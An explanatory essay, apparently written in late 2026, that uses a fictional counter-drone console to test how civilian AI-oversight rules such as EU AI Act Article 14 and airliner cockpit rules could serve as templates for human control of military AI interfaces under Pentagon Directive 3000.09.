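# Civilian human oversight standards as templates for military AI interfaces

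## What is human oversight of a weapon, and why look to civilian rules for it?

Human oversight of an AI system is the ability of assigned people to understand, monitor, override and stop the system while it is in use. People oversee a weapon through the weapon interface, which consists of the displays, alerts, controls and procedures they use to direct or supervise it. The operator is the person who uses the interface. The commander, who authorises the use of force, is usually a different person and often works from another location.

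A human operator watches almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). States say they want to keep it that way. A draft report before the UN's expert group on such weapons requires human judgement and control, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges governments not to weaken that text. But an engineer can't tell from a phrase like "human judgement and control" what to put on a screen or what a stop button has to do. Civilian rule-makers have had to deal with those questions for airliner cockpits and, more recently, for AI products.

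### An invented console

The following console is fictional. It defends a military base on the edge of a town against drones, and one operator runs it. A commander in another building authorises the use of force, sets the rules under which the console may fire, and talks to the operator over a voice link.

The screen shows a map with a symbol for every object that the base's radar, radio receivers and cameras have picked up. Software follows each object as a "track" and classifies it as a hostile drone, a friendly drone, a civilian aircraft, a bird or unknown, with a confidence figure beside the label. A list on the right ranks the tracks by threat, and a panel below it recommends an interceptor for the top track. The interceptor is either a small drone, which the operator can recall while the radio link holds, or a gun round, which nobody can recall.

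The operator can relabel a track, block fire against it, approve or refuse a recommendation, pick the other interceptor, or recall one in flight. A separate stop button prevents all new firing and recalls every interceptor drone in the air. The console has three modes:

- **Watch:** the console tracks, ranks and recommends, but cannot fire.
- **Approve:** the console fires only after the operator approves the engagement, meaning one use of a weapon against a selected target.
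- **Veto:** the console fires by itself at any track it has classed as hostile inside a zone that the commander has drawn, unless the operator blocks the shot. Only the commander can permit this mode.

Defense Advancement's *New Fire Control Framework Supports Evolving Counter-UAS Demands* describes IBCS-M, a system that combines sensor data and automates fire control so that a single operator can manage several threats at once. COTS Journal's *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS* reports that the US counter-drone task force has picked Lattice, made by the American defence company Anduril, as its command platform for detecting, tracking and identifying drones.

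### One engagement, from detection to assessment

Military planners divide an engagement into a series of steps called a kill chain. *Defensive Counter-Air Operations* (Schmidt and Pronk, 2021) applies the usual American version to drones: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Suppose a small drone is heading for a base.

Someone or something has to notice the drone, but small drones fly low and reflect little radar energy, so sensors pick them up late and lose them easily. The operator watches for alerts and odd-looking tracks, and also has to keep a track continuous while one sensor hands it to another, which *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* lists as a typical task. If the track jumps from the drone to a passing bird, every judgement made about the drone is then applied to the bird. The interface therefore has to combine the data from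 all the sensors in a single display. Many sites lack such a display. Small Wars Journal describes operators who see radio detections on one screen, radar tracks on another and video on a third, and have to combine them in their heads.

The next step is identification, which air defenders call "fix". It establishes whether the object is a bird or a drone and, if it is a drone, whose it is. Schmidt and Pronk think this is especially hard in peacetime, because so many people now fly drones for fun. The operator can correct a wrong label only if the screen shows the evidence for it, such as a camera image or a radio signal, and not just the word "hostile" and a percentage.

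The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a scenario in which an attack-drone pilot's on-board AI cannot tell friend from foe because both armies use similar equipment. She keeps the autonomous mode off while she flies over her own troops. She needs to be certain that it is off, so a clear display of the current mode matters as much as a clear display of the target.

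People can do most at the authorisation stage. According to Schmidt and Pronk, this stage includes a last check of the classification and identification, and approval under the law and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when it may fire. At the console, the operator compares the recommendation with the camera picture, checks what lies beneath the likely point of interception, and then approves, refuses or calls the commander. Refusing should be as easy as approving. A US handbook on counter-drone defence treats shooting a drone down as the last resort and often the least valuable result, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*.

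After the order to fire, a person's options depend on the weapon. In the European Defence Agency's scenario, the pilot confirms both the autonomous mode and the target, an armoured troop carrier. Her video cuts out several hundred metres short of it, and from then on nobody can abort. At the console, the recall button works for an interceptor drone with a good link but not for a round from the gun. The interface has to show the operator whether recall is still possible, because a button that stays lit when it no longer works is probably worse than no button.

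The assessment after a shot determines whether the next step is an all-clear, a second shot or a warning to whatever the drone was flying towards. The pilot learns that she has hit the carrier only because a teammate has a video feed from another aircraft, and by then her next drone is ready to fly. An interface should show what a sensor detected separately from what the software predicted, because otherwise the operator cannot tell a destroyed drone from a lost track.

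### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human's place in this sequence in terms of a control loop. An operator *in* the loop has to act before the weapon fires. An operator *on* the loop watches the weapon work and can step in. An operator *out of* the loop has no role once the weapon is active. The console's Approve mode puts the operator in the loop and its Veto mode puts them on the loop, though the operator, screen and interceptors are the same in both modes.

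Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* compares the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" with the categories in US policy. "In the loop" roughly matches a semi-autonomous weapon system, which engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. "On the loop" is closest to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The match is loose in places, since an operator who selects "that formation of tanks" has not approved each tank, and the formation may scatter before the weapons arrive. Policy can also move a weapon from one category to another. Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive indicated in 2023 that the operator still makes the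 final decision on each engagement.

Live supervision is sometimes impossible. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, give several reasons: an enemy jams communications, an attack comes too fast for a human to respond, or there are more systems or more information than people can follow. Commanders can then exercise control only in advance, by limiting where, when and against what the weapon may act and setting the conditions under which it must abort. The European Defence Agency calls this "human-before-the-loop". The zone that the commander draws for Veto mode is an example. People still shape what the weapon does, but they make their decisions earlier and know less about what it will encounter.

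### Nominal and effective control

The loop terms describe where a person is in the sequence, but not whether that person can do anything useful there. Control is *nominal* when a person is only present, and *effective* when the person can change the outcome. Boardman and McNeish describe nominal control as an illusion of control, in which an organisation includes a human to satisfy a policy, or to take the blame as a "moral crumple zone", but the human has too little time, understanding or power to affect the outcome.

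To get beyond the illusion, a NATO research team broke human control into six dimensions, which Boardman and McNeish set out:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does
- time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

All six come in degrees. An operator in Approve mode who has thirty recommendations waiting and no camera image for any of them is in the loop throughout but controls very little. An operator in Veto mode with two slow tracks and a good picture of each may control much more.

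Civilian research has produced a similar list, with an addition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access (knowing what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions to be effective. The last two concern the person. An exhausted operator lacks self-control in this sense. An operator whose superiors punish hesitation but forgive mistaken shots may lack the intention to refuse, which no display can fix. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that oversight can also be spread across several people and levels of an organisation. The console's commander, who permits the modes and draws the zones, does part of the overseeing.

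*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, uses the term particularly for systems that give people recommendations. The console is such a system, and after a hundred sound recommendations an operator may approve the next one without looking.

A *safe state* is a condition in which a stopped system causes no unacceptable harm. Article 14 requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts a system in a safe state, but does not define the term. Stopping a factory robot is often enough to make it safe, because a motionless arm won't hit anyone. But stopping a weapon's console while a hostile drone is inbound may not be safe, because the drone will continue its attack.

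### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every shot fired from the console. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so shooting down an incoming drone is an attack. The ICRC's position paper explains the resulting duties.

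*Distinction* means the parties must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. An enemy attack drone is a military objective by its nature, while a hobbyist's quadcopter of the same size is a civilian object.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The attacker has to judge this before attacking. At the console, that judgment depends largely on where the wreckage will fall.

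*Precaution* requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) records the customary rule that they must also take "all feasible precautions" to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

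An operator can carry out the duty to cancel an attack only if the interface shows when circumstances change and lets the operator stop the weapon. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons need to be designed so that the user can monitor the circumstances and intervene in time. It adds that when a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require the attacker to use another weapon that allows intervention, if doing so is feasible.

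### Three civilian sources

The AI Act regulates products and places duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses it. Systems in the Act's high-risk category must let the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override output, and stop the systems. The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so it can only be a template for overseeing weapons.

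The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a management system standard, which an organisation applies to its processes in a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. The standard covers policies, risks and responsibilities but not the details of particular AI applications, so a manufacturer could follow it faithfully and still build a console with an ineffective stop button.

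The main US flight-deck rule, section 25.1302 in the eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, covers equipment that airliner pilots use from their normal seats. The manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely perform every task associated with the equipment's intended function, as the manufacturer declares it. Controls must suit the urgency, frequency and duration of the tasks, and the crew must be able to intervene. The US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* gives the rule's purpose as reducing crew errors caused by design and enabling crews to detect and manage the errors they do make.

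### Why borrow from them?

Civilian rules are appealing because they can turn a principle into something an inspector can check. Military principles are often too general for that. US policy, for example, asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security points out that the phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that they had left it vague on purpose because the right level changes with the setting. That is a fair reason, but it also means that nobody can test the example console against the phrase and report a pass or a fail.

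The NATO group that followed up on the six dimensions got closer by drafting sample requirements for engineers. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. The square brackets are in the original and mark the hard part, the criteria that each project has to set for itself.

Section 25.1302 sets out a procedure rather than a universal number. It requires working out the tasks from the intended function, working out what each task demands of the controls and displays, and then proving that a trained crew can do it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), adds design considerations and means of compliance, which are the agreed kinds of evidence, such as analysis, simulation or flight test. Under a rule of this kind, "the operator can refuse a recommendation" would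 become a set of tasks that trained operators would have to perform in a trial.

Article 14 is less helpful for showing that oversight works. Kowalczewska (2024), in *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*, reports the criticism that it gives providers procedural guidance but little of substance on whether the oversight is effective, though she still considers it a solid starting point. She also argues that the military exemption rests mainly on the division of powers between the EU and its member states, and only secondarily on a separate ethics for military AI. If she is right, the exemption itself is not an argument against using Article 14 as a template.

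Some researchers have begun applying civilian rules to weapons. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) draws on Article 14's stop clause in a scoring system for human control of cyber weapons. A weapon scores 0 for override if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable in operation, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any time. The console's interceptor drones would score 0.5 because an enemy can jam the recall link. Override has a weight of 0.30 in the total score, the largest of five weights. The paper calls these weights illustrative and reports finding no published set to base them on, so the total is much less exact than it looks.

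Conditions in war also differ from those the civilian rules were written for. Kowalczewska notes that the military debate focuses more on commanders, while the AI Act focuses on providers. The ICRC says that hacking, spoofing and deliberate deception make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. For example, makers of airliner displays do not normally have to plan for an opponent who studies the display and builds a drone that looks like a bird on it.

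## What do military rules already require of a weapon's interface?

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main American rule for weapons that can select targets or help an operator to do so. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat, but not cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. The fictional console falls under the directive because it directs fire in its Approve and Veto modes. A console with only a Watch mode might not. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, argue that software that recommends targets to commanders is not a weapon system (*The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Council on Foreign Relations).

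### The interface clauses

Above all, the directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains this as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person does not have to approve every shot, but may assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it work by itself. At the console, the commander exercises some of this judgment by drawing the zone for Veto mode.

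The directive then turns to the interface. So that operators can make informed decisions about targets, it must:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by making clear which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform
- give transparent feedback on the system's status
- give clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off

The first clause is the most useful to a designer. It more or less requires the console to display its current mode, because the mode determines whether the next shot needs the operator's approval. An inspector could check this by asking trained operators what the console will do next if they don't touch it.

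The second clause covers the status of the *system*. The console could report the health of every radar and the charge of every interceptor, and still show nothing about a target except the word "hostile" and a percentage. A lawyer might argue that an operator who can't see the evidence for a label isn't making an informed decision. Another clause requires data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, but those personnel could be engineers going through the logs a week later. None of these clauses mentions a camera image or the houses under the point of interception.

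The third clause covers switching off a function, which is also different from stopping an engagement that has already begun. Under the glossary, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, the category that fits Veto mode, must let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This requirement is hard to meet with the gun because nobody can recall a round. The operator can intervene only between the console's decision to fire and the shot, and the directive sets no minimum length for that interval.

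### Time, area and a lost link

A weapon must complete each engagement within the timeframe and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must either terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Suppose the console launches an interceptor drone at a target inside the zone, and the target flies out over the town. The commander meant to permit fire only inside the zone, so the interceptor must turn back or request the operator's input. The interface therefore needs a way to request that input, and it must show enough information for the operator to respond quickly.

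An interceptor with a jammed link can't request operator input. Read literally, the clause then requires it to terminate the engagement, but only if the engagement has gone outside the intended limits. An interceptor that loses contact but stays on course inside the zone may continue the engagement.

The 2023 text has no separate clause on lost communications. It mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure, along with jamming, spoofing and decoys. The original 2012 directive had such a clause, which required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets by themselves after losing contact. Horowitz described the 2023 changes to reporters as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. That may be true of this change, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon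 still limits it to targets that an operator has selected. The text is less clear about what the operator should see when the link fails. "Transparent feedback on system status" presumably includes a warning that the recall button no longer works, but a designer has to infer this.

### Testing and senior review

All weapons under the directive go through verification and realistic testing, including tests against an adversary who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected emergent behaviour and confirm that the military can reprogram the AI quickly with new data. After a software change, they must also check that critical safety features still work.

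All of these tests concern the machine. The directive's section on testing does not mention operators or interfaces, though a realistic operational test will normally have someone at the controls. The section's aim to "minimize failures" is also looser than it sounds, because the glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, and gives no figure for what is acceptable.

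The directive addresses operators in senior review, a special approval that some autonomous weapons need before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The three officials must then verify that the interface, doctrine and training together have been demonstrated to allow such judgment, and that trained operators can readily understand the interface. This is the closest the directive comes to the airliner rule.

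The console would probably never reach those officials. The directive exempts an autonomous weapon from senior review if an operator supervises it, it targets only equipment, not people, and it defends an installation with people in it during time-critical or saturation attacks. Veto mode at a base under drone attack fits that description. The exemption has a history. Horowitz and Kahn point out that since the 1980s, the Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns have been able to fire at incoming threats faster than any human could. The interface clauses and testing duties still apply to exempt weapons, but the exemption removes the one step at which senior officials must see a demonstration that people can exercise judgment through the interface.

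Perhaps few weapons have gone through senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, and officials would not discuss later cases with DefenseScoop (2023). The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since enacted a provision on the notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

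Counter-drone programmes now face pressure to move faster. In a November 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to employ counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Legal reviews continue, and now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. An official who wanted to hold back the console until its makers had fixed a confusing display might have to report the delay as a risk. The memo does not require a similar report when a console goes into service on time with a bad display.

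### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text remains the one to work from.

The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version would have to do. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". For the console, that would cover watching a track and calling back an interceptor. The definition does not specify who must be able to take the action, or how quickly.

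Senator Ruben Gallego doubts that 90 days allowed enough analysis. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he warned Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. He added that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents deliberately, since the US could lose access to a host country's bases after a serious enough one. He also asked how the new directive would handle targeting recommendations from AI. If the Pentagon changes the directive, it must notify Congress within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

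### The draft defence bill for 2027

Congress may put some of these requirements into law first. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what it would require of the weapons it covers. They would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
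- include ways to intervene in or terminate their operation
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Several of these items go further than the directive. An autonomous weapon that passes senior review can now operate with no live supervision, and a general duty to allow supervision would seem to rule that out. If the weapon shot down a hobbyist's quadcopter, the records would let investigators compare the data behind the label "hostile" with what the operator saw at the console, and the near-miss reports might show that other operators had almost made the same mistake. The monitoring clause is weaker because "adequate", like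 "appropriate", still leaves someone to decide what an operator needs to see.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive could then cover target-recommendation software that now arguably falls outside it.

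Neither the House nor the Senate version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization was law by mid-October. The full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. A 30 November Pentagon memo on the department's own plan for such a command still allowed for the possibility that Congress would not legislate (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

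### Buttons, guards and software

Older engineering rules deal with the controls themselves. MIL-STD-1472, the US military's design standard for human engineering, covers the legibility of displays, the size and spacing of controls, and ways to prevent accidental operation, such as covers, recesses and interlocks. An engineer can apply much of it with a ruler or a light meter. The standard can help fix a stop button that a sleeve might catch, but it is much less help in deciding whether the operator needs a camera image before approving a shot.

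NATO's standardisation agreement on safety-critical computing in munitions (STANAG 4404) and its guidance on the safety of such software (AOP-52) include two design rules that apply directly to weapon interfaces. Starting a potentially hazardous function should take at least two separate operator actions, so that a single slip cannot trigger it. Cancelling it should take only one action, which returns the system to a safe state.

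These rules are more concrete than the directive's interface clauses, and they deliberately make stopping easier than firing. Approve mode could comply easily because the operator selects a track and then confirms the shot, and a single press cancels it. Veto mode fits the rules badly. The commander and operator may take several actions to switch it on, but the console then fires without any operator action, so the two-action rule applies to the change of mode but not to the shots that follow. The rule on cancelling also assumes that the designers have found a safe state for the system to return to, which is difficult when a hostile drone is approaching.

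Directive 3000.09 cites a military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and a cybersecurity instruction in its clause on system safety, but its clauses on the human-machine interface cite no standard. How far a particular console follows the older military interface rules therefore depends largely on its contract.

### The argument over "appropriate"

The UK Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, also use the word "appropriate". The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the phrase "appropriate human oversight" from the November 2024 version. In its wider policy, the UK promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's AI principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states instead backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN expert group, though Just Security considers that phrase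 equally ambiguous.

The American argument is that the right level of human oversight depends on the setting. Just Security adds that it also depends on the weapon's function, the time available to engage and how the weapon might fail. This is plausible, since asking for approval of each shot at the console makes sense when two slow drones approach over farmland, but could mean that most get through when forty arrive at once. Rapid change in technology is another reason to avoid detailed rules. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy on AI may be out of date after six months. Horowitz said that he and his colleagues wrote the 2023 text to be adaptable, and he and Kahn later described the Senate draft as "micro-level regulation".

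Critics reply that nobody can check a weapon against the phrase. NOTUS found that the Senate bill repeats it without describing what human judgment would look like. The Pentagon has not clarified it either. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the Congressional Research Service says that requiring human judgment over the use of force does not imply a human in the loop. The directive's text supports this reading, since it sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons.

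The critics are right that the phrase can't be checked as it stands, but the American argument for flexibility doesn't rule out a testable standard. The criteria can vary between weapons, as long as somebody writes them down before each test. The directive assigns part of this job to the under secretary for research, who has to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of these weapons, which would seem to include a display or a stop button. The public text contains no such requirements for an interface, and outsiders can't tell whether individual programmes have written good ones.

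### Evidence, workload and a pass mark

Suppose two companies build the console. The first shows the operator a camera picture of each track, the sensor readings behind its label and a map of the buildings underneath. The second shows only a red symbol and "hostile, 94%" for each track. Both display the mode clearly, report the system's status and have a guarded fire control and a single stop button. The second company could plausibly argue that it complies with the directive's interface clauses and the NATO rules, because none of them states what an operator must know about a target before firing.

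The directive also doesn't limit workload. It sets no maximum on how many tracks one person may supervise or how many alerts may arrive in a minute, and no minimum time to block a shot in Veto mode. It does require the military departments to certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. Training helps, but even a well-trained operator with three seconds per track will probably approve whatever the console recommends.

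There is also no pass mark for oversight. A useful trial would mix wrong labels with right ones, then count how many wrong labels the operators catch and how many sound recommendations they refuse by mistake. The Pentagon's operational test office is the obvious body to set standards for such a trial. The Senate draft would give that office more to do, but the Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Until someone sets a pass mark, a console could pass its operational test even if the operator approved every recommendation, as long as the recommendations in that test happened to be right.

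## What does the EU AI Act require, and how far does its military exemption reach?

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't set a pass mark for oversight either, but it specifies much more precisely than Directive 3000.09 what a person must be able to do. The European Commission's current text of the article includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The Act does not cover the console, but the following discussion assumes that its makers had to comply.

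### Oversight as a design duty

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The word "effectively" makes this a requirement about results, so a console with the right buttons would fail if the operator never had time to press them. Requiring oversight during use also seems to rule out making every human decision beforehand. The commander's zone limits Veto mode in advance, but somebody would still have to be able to oversee the console once the drones arrived, which Directive 3000.09 does not require.

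Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from using the system. This aim fits a weapon badly because it gives no way to weigh those risks against the harm from an attack that the system would have stopped. Using the console can endanger residents under the falling wreckage, the crews of civilian aircraft and the soldiers on the base. But the incoming drone also endangers the soldiers, so a blocked shot can harm them just as a mistaken shot can harm the town.

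The paragraph also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is useful for weapons. A tired commander might leave Veto mode on overnight in case the attack resumes, and an operator might approve a whole queue of recommendations just to clear it. A designer who foresaw these misuses would limit how long the mode can stay on and leave out any "approve all" button.

Under paragraph 3, providers can build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The block button is a built-in measure, while a limit on the length of an operator's shift is one for the deployer. The provider has to identify both kinds before delivery, so the console's maker would have to think about staffing, which an army may consider outside the maker's role. The measures must also be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the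 context of use, so Veto mode should need more of them than Approve mode.

### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under point (a), the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A status page for the radars would cover only part of this, because a system without faults can still be unreliable in some conditions. If the makers tested the classifier on quadcopters in clear weather, the console should warn the operator when there is fog, when a track moves in a way that no quadcopter can, or when a track seems to have jumped from one object to another.

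Point (b) requires that the overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, which is hard to build into an interface. A banner reading "the AI can be wrong" would arguably comply, but operators would stop noticing it within a day. A better design would show the camera picture a moment before the AI's label, so that the operator forms a view first. But the text only requires awareness, and an operator can be aware of the bias and still rely too heavily on the AI.

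A bare "hostile, 94%" probably wouldn't satisfy point (c), which requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. The figure could mean that 94 of every 100 tracks with that score turned out to be hostile in tests, or it could be a raw score that nobody has compared with real outcomes. The interface would have to make clear which it is, and show the evidence for "hostile" along with the next most likely label. Point (c) refers to the interpretation tools "available", so a provider probably doesn't have to invent a new way of explaining a neural network, but a camera picture is already available.

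Point (d) covers the decision, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The console's refuse button and relabelling command let the operator disregard and override that output. Not using the system is harder, because if the gun can fire only through the console's AI, an operator who distrusts the classifier must either follow it or leave the base undefended. The interface would therefore need a manual path, in which the operator picks a track from the radar picture and aims without the AI's label or ranking. The operator can reverse a label or a recommendation, but in Veto mode the output is a shot, which the operator can reverse only by recalling an interceptor drone in time.

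Finally, under point (e), the overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The text joins the two with "or", but a weapon needs both. Intervening lets an operator steer one interceptor away from houses while the rest of the defence keeps running, whereas the stop button shuts down the whole defence. A designer would also have to decide what counts as the system. If it is only the control room software, a button that froze the screen while two interceptors flew on might comply. If it includes the interceptors, the button has to reach them, and the screen should list any that it can't reach.

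Only one provision of the article, paragraph 5, requires a second person, and it applies to remote biometric identification.

### How much do the qualifiers take away?

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities, and the provider decides first what it means. The console's maker might show pictures for only the top five tracks, arguing that cameras cannot turn fast enough to photograph forty drones. Article 14 contains no test for whether that is a sensible compromise or an excuse to buy fewer cameras.

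Still, the qualifiers can be read more strictly. Oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks, and because a mistaken shot can kill, proportionality should raise the requirements. Paragraph 1 also requires effective oversight without adding "as appropriate". On this reading, a provider can choose the means but must still ensure that a person can oversee the system. A provider would probably prefer the looser reading, which would let it omit an ability altogether. No court has had to choose between the two, because Article 14 does not yet apply.

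"When technically feasible" qualifies only the measures built into the system. A gun round can't be recalled once fired, for example, but the provider could tell the deployer to fire the gun only over farmland. A good general rule for weapons would be that the user has to restrict in advance whatever the designer can't make stoppable. Article 14 doesn't state this rule, which follows only if paragraph 3 is read together with the demand for effective oversight in paragraph 1.

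The Act's qualifiers are vague, like "appropriate levels of human judgment" in American policy, but they apply to specific abilities, such as overriding a recommendation. The Act still calls for that ability, so an inspector can ask the maker why it is missing. A military version could keep the qualifiers and require the maker to justify in writing every ability it limits.

### Instructions for the user, people for the job

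An operator can't oversee a system whose weaknesses only its makers know. European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what the provider has to tell the deployer. The operation of a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and the instructions for use must be concise, complete, correct and clear. Among other things, they must give:

- the system's intended purpose
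- the accuracy that the provider measured in tests and that the deployer can expect, and the circumstances that may affect it
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- the human oversight measures, including those that help people to interpret the output
- the necessary hardware, maintenance and software updates

For the console, the second item would mean telling its users how often the classifier misidentifies birds as hostile drones, and how much its performance drops in rain or under jamming. Buyers could use those figures to compare consoles. The figures would be less reliable in war than in a factory, because the enemy can change its drones soon after the test. An army would also have to keep them secret, because an enemy who knew when the classifier fails could use those conditions to evade it.

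The instructions go to the deployer, which for a weapon would be an army, not the person on shift. If the army doesn't pass them on, even excellent instructions won't help the operator, so oversight also has to rely on the abilities in Article 14.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duties. Deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For a military reader, the authority requirement is probably the most valuable. A junior operator may know that a label is wrong and have a working refuse button, but hesitate to use it while a commander on the voice link is demanding a shot. Under a rule like this, the army would have to settle beforehand that the operator may refuse without asking permission. "Support" could cover relief at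 the end of a shift or an extra operator during a large attack, but the text sets no staffing level and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Deployers must also suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. A company can usually switch off a faulty recruitment tool and read the applications itself, but a base under attack may have no other defence. A military version of this rule would therefore need an intermediate step, such as switching from Veto mode to Approve mode. Article 26 also covers log-keeping and incident reporting.

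The split between provider and deployer may not last long in the field either. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations, and armies at war change their software often. If a unit retrained the console's classifier on last week's drones, it might become responsible for the instructions and accuracy figures, with nobody on the base qualified to produce them. That would be a strange duty for a unit under fire, but someone does need to check that the new version still recognises civilian aircraft.

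### Later dates and an unfinished standard

Most of the Act's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The rules for high-risk systems were to start then as well, but in July the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include certain police and border-control tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

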